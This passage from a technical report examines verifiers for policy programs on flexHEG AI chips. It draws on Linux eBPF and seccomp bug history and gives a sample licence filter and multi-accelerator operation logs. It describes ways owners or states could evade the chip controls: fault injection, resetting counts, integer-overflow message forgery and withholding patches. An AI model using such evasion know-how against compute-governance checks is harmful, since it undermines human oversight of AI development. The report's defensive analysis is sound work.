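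Every software check relies on the processor to carry out its instructions correctly, and an attacker with physical access can also interfere with that. Disturbing the power supply while an unprotected device checks a signature can make an invalid signature pass, which a sound verifier can't prevent. Petrie and Aarne suggest measures such as repeating important steps, or running the same instructions on three processors from different manufacturers and taking a majority vote.

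The signers may be a threat too. A state could try to use the mechanism to sabotage a rival's chips by shutting them down or introducing subtle errors into their computations. The state might insert a weakness while helping to design the device, or persuade enough other signers to approve a harmful update.

### What a verifier would add to signatures

A verifier would first help contain honest mistakes. The signers may approve a program in good faith without noticing a bug, and the chip's owner can then feed it millions of odd inputs until one makes it write outside its memory, much as an attacker might send hostile packets to a signed eBPF program. A verifier that demands proof that every memory access stays in bounds would catch most such errors before the program reached a chip.

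The second benefit would be a limit on what the signers can do. Suppose the device lets a policy program read only a short record of measurements and return only "continue" or "stop". Even if every signer colluded, they couldn't use such a program to copy a model's weights onto the network. If the record also leaves out the device's identity and location, the program can't directly single out one country's chips. It could still stop every chip, or only those running a kind of workload that one country needs.

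The verifier matters most when a program needs approval from only *k* of *n* signers and *k* is less than *n*. A signer in the minority may have had no chance to review a program that the others approved, but the verifier would still enforce certain limits that protect that signer. If all *n* must sign, each can inspect the code and refuse it, so the verifier mainly guards against problems they all missed.

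*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses rules that would restrict future rules and describes them as hard to implement. One difficulty is stating precisely that no future rule should favour or harm particular states. A verifier couldn't enforce a requirement that broad, but it could enforce cruder limits with exact meanings, such as "reads nothing outside the record" and "ends within 4,096 instructions".

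But a verifier can't limit signers who can replace it. In the published design, an update is a complete firmware image, so *k* signers could change a verifier inside the firmware. The designers would need to separate the policy programs from a base that contains the verifier, the signature check and the code that stops the chip. Changing the base could then require all *n* signatures, while a new policy would need only *k*. Petrie and Aarne already allow different thresholds for different kinds of update.

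### The objection that a verifier is more code to trust

A verifier adds code to the trusted computing base, and verifiers have a poor record, so adding one to a chip needs a justification. CVE-2016-4557 let users become root even through a program that the Linux verifier rejected, because the verifier made a mistake in handling it.

If the device checks signatures before it runs the verifier, the owner can't submit programs to the verifier and so can't use most of the attacks in the Linux record. Signers could still exploit a verifier bug, but if signatures were the only check, they could run the same hostile code without needing a bug. Adding a verifier after the signature check should therefore not make hostile code any more powerful.

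A verifier on the device could also do harm by rejecting a good update shortly before the old one expired, which would lock a whole fleet of chips. In a milder case on Linux, false rejections took down a cluster's network. Signers can reduce the risk by running the same verifier on every program before they sign it. Perhaps a bigger worry is that signers would review programs less carefully, or accept a lower *k*, because they expected the verifier to catch everything.

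A stronger answer to the objection would be a verifier with no exploitable bugs. In the talk *flexHEG* (2025), Dalrymple, who originated the concept, argues that this is possible for software, citing HACMS, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017. This seems plausible for a checker as short as seccomp's, but much less so for something like the Linux verifier, which developers change faster than researchers can prove it correct. A proof also needs a specification, and *BeePL* (2025) points out that the rules for a safe eBPF program have never had a formal, explicit one. The designers of a chip verifier could write a specification before they wrote the code.

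### A licence and a limit

Consider the policy "stop if the licence has expired or the operation count exceeds the limit". It fits a filter like seccomp's, which reads a fixed record and returns an action. Suppose the base firmware regularly fills in this record:

| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | The record's format number |
| 4–7 | The current time, in seconds since the start of 2026 |
| 8–11 | The time when the licence expires, in the same units |
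| 12–23 | The number of operations so far, with the largest digits first |

The count has 12 bytes, the size that Petrie and Aarne choose. By their figures, an Nvidia H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so an eight-byte count would wrap round to 0 after only about two and a half hours.

The registers in a classic BPF filter hold only four bytes, so an exact comparison could take three steps. One step is enough if the limit is a multiple of 2⁶⁴. The multiple just below 10²⁶ is 5,421,010 × 2⁶⁴, which is lower by less than one part in six million. The filter then needs only the first four bytes of the count:

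1. Load the four bytes at position 0, the format number.
2. If they are not 1, jump to line 10.
3. Load the four bytes at position 8, the expiry time.
4. Copy them to the second register.
5. Load the four bytes at position 4, the current time.
6. If the current time is at least the value in the second register, jump to line 10.
7. Load the four bytes at position 12, the top third of the count.
8. If they are at least 5,421,010, jump to line 10.
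9. Return "continue".
10. Return "stop".

Line 2 has the same purpose as the architecture check in a seccomp filter. If new firmware rearranged the record, an old filter would stop the chip instead of reading the wrong number.

A checker like seccomp's can establish that this program is safe without tracking any values. Each of its four loads reads from a constant position inside the record. All its jumps go forwards, so it runs at most ten instructions. The guarantee processor can interpret them, which removes the JIT compiler from the trusted computing base. Linux compiles filters because it may run them on every packet or system call, but a chip could run this program once a second.

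The checker doesn't establish that the record is true. The clock has to be secure. Petrie and Aarne note that if the device counts processor cycles instead, an owner could leave chips idle to save up time. The operation count is even harder to secure. Ansari considers the performance counters in existing chips the weakest basis for it, because firmware can access them and their designers intended them for debugging.

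The rule itself may also be too weak. An owner could stop just short of the limit, save the partly trained model, restart the chip with the count at 0 and load the model again. Petrie and Aarne would address this by delaying outside data, perhaps for months, unless an auditor has approved it. The ten lines above include no such delay, but they would still pass both the signature check and the checker.

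This policy may not need a program. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes fixed circuits that do much the same thing. Each has an allowance that starts at 0 when the chip powers on, rises when the circuit receives a valid licence, and falls by one with each authorised operation. At 0, the circuit stops performing some task that the chip needs. A chip could contain 10,000 of these circuits in about 0.5% of its area, and an attacker would have to defeat most of them.

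This design has no loadable code, so it needs no verifier. The authority can change the allowance through the licence but can't introduce a different kind of rule, and a mistake in the circuits would last as long as the chip. If governments only want an expiry date and a limit, the fixed circuits look better. A filter becomes worthwhile when they expect to combine measurements in ways they can't yet specify.

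### A log for a million accelerators

Developers train large models on many accelerators at once, so a count for one chip says little about the whole run. Adding up the totals as chips exchange data doesn't work either, because it counts some operations twice. Petrie and Aarne instead give each accelerator a log with a separate entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data. Here is their example, in which A sends data to B and B sends the result back:

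| Event | With one running total | With a log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
| B receives A's data and performs 1,000 | B has 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| A receives the result | A has 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |

The log gives the correct total of 3,000. To merge two logs, a device adds any sources it doesn't have and keeps the larger count for each source that appears in both. Receiving the same log twice doesn't change the result. Each entry takes 16 bytes for the accelerator's session number and 12 for its count, so the log for a million accelerators takes about 30 MB.

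A seccomp-style filter can't maintain the log, because it has no loops and keeps no data between runs. Another component has to do this, and it has to handle messages from other devices safely.

Suppose each message starts with the number of entries. The program multiplies this by 28 to get the log's size and checks that the message is long enough. If it multiplies in 32 bits and the number given is 153,391,690, the result, 2³² + 24, wraps round to 24. The check passes, and the program reads far past the end of the message. The bug in Linux's firewall, CVE-2022-1015, was of this kind.

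The devices authenticate their messages, so the owner can't easily forge one. But an owner who had broken into a single enclosure could use that device's keys to forge messages to the others. One laborious physical attack might then let the owner attack the whole cluster through software.

**Fixed, audited code** in the base firmware could maintain the log and put the total in the record, in the 12 bytes that previously held one chip's count. The ten-line filter would then work unchanged. Axboe took this approach when he added filters to io_uring. The kernel fetches the data, and the filter language stays small. The merge is short and has a clear specification that researchers could prove it meets. A new kind of calculation would require a change to the base firmware and all the signatures needed for that change.

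*Kops* (2026) shows how developers might keep track of such additions. It adds fast native operations to eBPF, each with an equivalent sequence of ordinary bytecode. The existing verifier checks this sequence each time a program loads, and a computer-checked proof shows that the native code has the same effect. Beyond a common core, each operation adds only its native code to the trusted computing base. Merging a log is a larger task than any of these operations, but the same approach would suit it.

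With **an eBPF-style verifier**, the signers could replace the merging program without changing the base. The verifier would reject the faulty size check above, provided that it tracked the 32-bit multiplication correctly, which is where the Linux verifier has most often gone wrong. The loop is also a problem, because the Linux verifier stops after examining a million instructions and so can't step through a million entries one by one. It would have to check the loop body a few times and establish that further rounds add nothing new. This depends on comparing states, and Zingerman found that incomplete precision marks had let the Linux verifier miss an unsafe access in such a loop.

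The guarantee processor could isolate the merging program by confining it to its own region of memory or running it on a separate small processor. A stray write then couldn't reach the signing keys or the code that stops the chip. But the log is inside the region, so a stray write could still lower the count in the log, which is what a cheating owner wants. Isolation therefore wouldn't make the program's answer reliable. It also needs a timer, because nothing guarantees that the program will end.

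| | Fixed audited code | eBPF-style verifier | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message with a false length | Safe if the audit or proof covered it | Safe if the verifier is sound | Can't damage the rest of the device, but may corrupt the log |
| A merge that adds counts instead of keeping the larger | An audit or proof should find it | Passes | Passes |
| A new way of counting | Needs a new base | Needs a new program | Needs a new program |

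For this policy, fixed code seems the best choice, with isolation around it as a second defence. A general verifier would avoid the need to rewrite one short function, but it would bring in the hardest parts of eBPF.

The choice is less clear for more ambitious rules. Petrie and Aarne would eventually like to detect whether a workload involves reinforcement learning, and suggest that a language model could inspect the device's logs. No verifier like the one in Linux could show that such a program gives the right answer, but isolation could at least limit the program to giving an answer.

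### Design rules

The Linux record supports several rules for a chip that accepts policy programs. The last column shows which rules Petrie and Aarne propose and which are this report's inferences from the record.

| Rule | Case in the record | Basis for applying it to chips |
|---|---|---|
| Add facts to the record before adding power to the language | The io_uring filters, which can check data behind pointers without following them | Inference |
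| Reject anything for which the checker has no rule | CVE-2022-23222, in which the verifier allowed arithmetic on pointer types missing from a list | Inference |
| Copy an update into protected memory, then check and run that copy | CVE-2010-3880, in which the kernel checked one string of bytes and ran another | Inference |
| Refuse versions older than a stored minimum | Linux's signing scheme, which has no version number to compare | Petrie and Aarne |
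| Require more signatures for the checker than for a policy | Full root access, which lets its holder avoid the verifier by loading a kernel module | Petrie and Aarne for separate thresholds; inference for this use |
| Don't let run-time checks depend on the checker's conclusions | The first limits on pointer arithmetic, which Paul got round because the verifier had calculated them | Inference |
| Interpret policy programs, on a processor without speculative execution | CVE-2021-29154 in the JIT compiler, and the *Training Solo* attacks | Inference |
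| Test every change to the checker against all earlier bugs | The error in linked registers, which returned after Borkmann had fixed it | Inference |

Under the second rule, a checker that rejects whatever it doesn't recognise will sometimes reject a good program, and a device that stops when a check is inconclusive will sometimes stop a lawful workload. Signers can find most of these failures by testing each program on ordinary devices before releasing it. They should still agree in advance on how to extend the old version if a new one fails.

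The fourth rule conflicts with another idea in the flexHEG reports, a permanent baseline that would always allow some computation even if the signers withdrew everything else. The baseline would protect owners from abuse, but Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that nobody could patch a flaw in it without the owner's cooperation, so it would be an old version that the device could never reject.

### Where the comparison with Linux breaks down

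A chip might run only a handful of policy programs, whereas Linux has to accept many programs from developers who complain when the verifier rejects them. Several soundness bugs came from code that kernel developers had added to reduce these rejections. Chip policy developers could instead rewrite a program until a strict checker accepted it. In this respect, the Linux record probably overstates the risk for chips.

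The checker could also change much more slowly than Linux's. If a chip's policy language stayed the same for five years, a proof about its checker would stay valid too. This advantage might not last, because flexHEG is meant to let governments adapt their rules as AI changes, and every rule that doesn't fit the record will create pressure for a richer language.

Patching a guarantee processor would be far harder than patching Linux. Most Linux administrators want a security fix and can install it when it is ready. A fix for a guarantee processor first needs signatures from states that may disagree, and then must reach chips whose owners may prefer to keep the flaw. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore the fix for up to three months. Because the design is open source, the fix would also show owners where the flaw is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled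 Guarantees* suggests that the first versions should expire after a month or so, to allow quick repairs.

Delay could also do more harm. A firmware flaw might let one state free many of its chips from the restrictions at once, while its rivals' chips remained restricted. The same report warns that this possibility could make states less willing to join an agreement.

Linux could also stop accepting eBPF programs from ordinary users without losing much, but a flexHEG device that enforces current rules needs to keep accepting updates, because it locks or falls back to its baseline when the current version expires.
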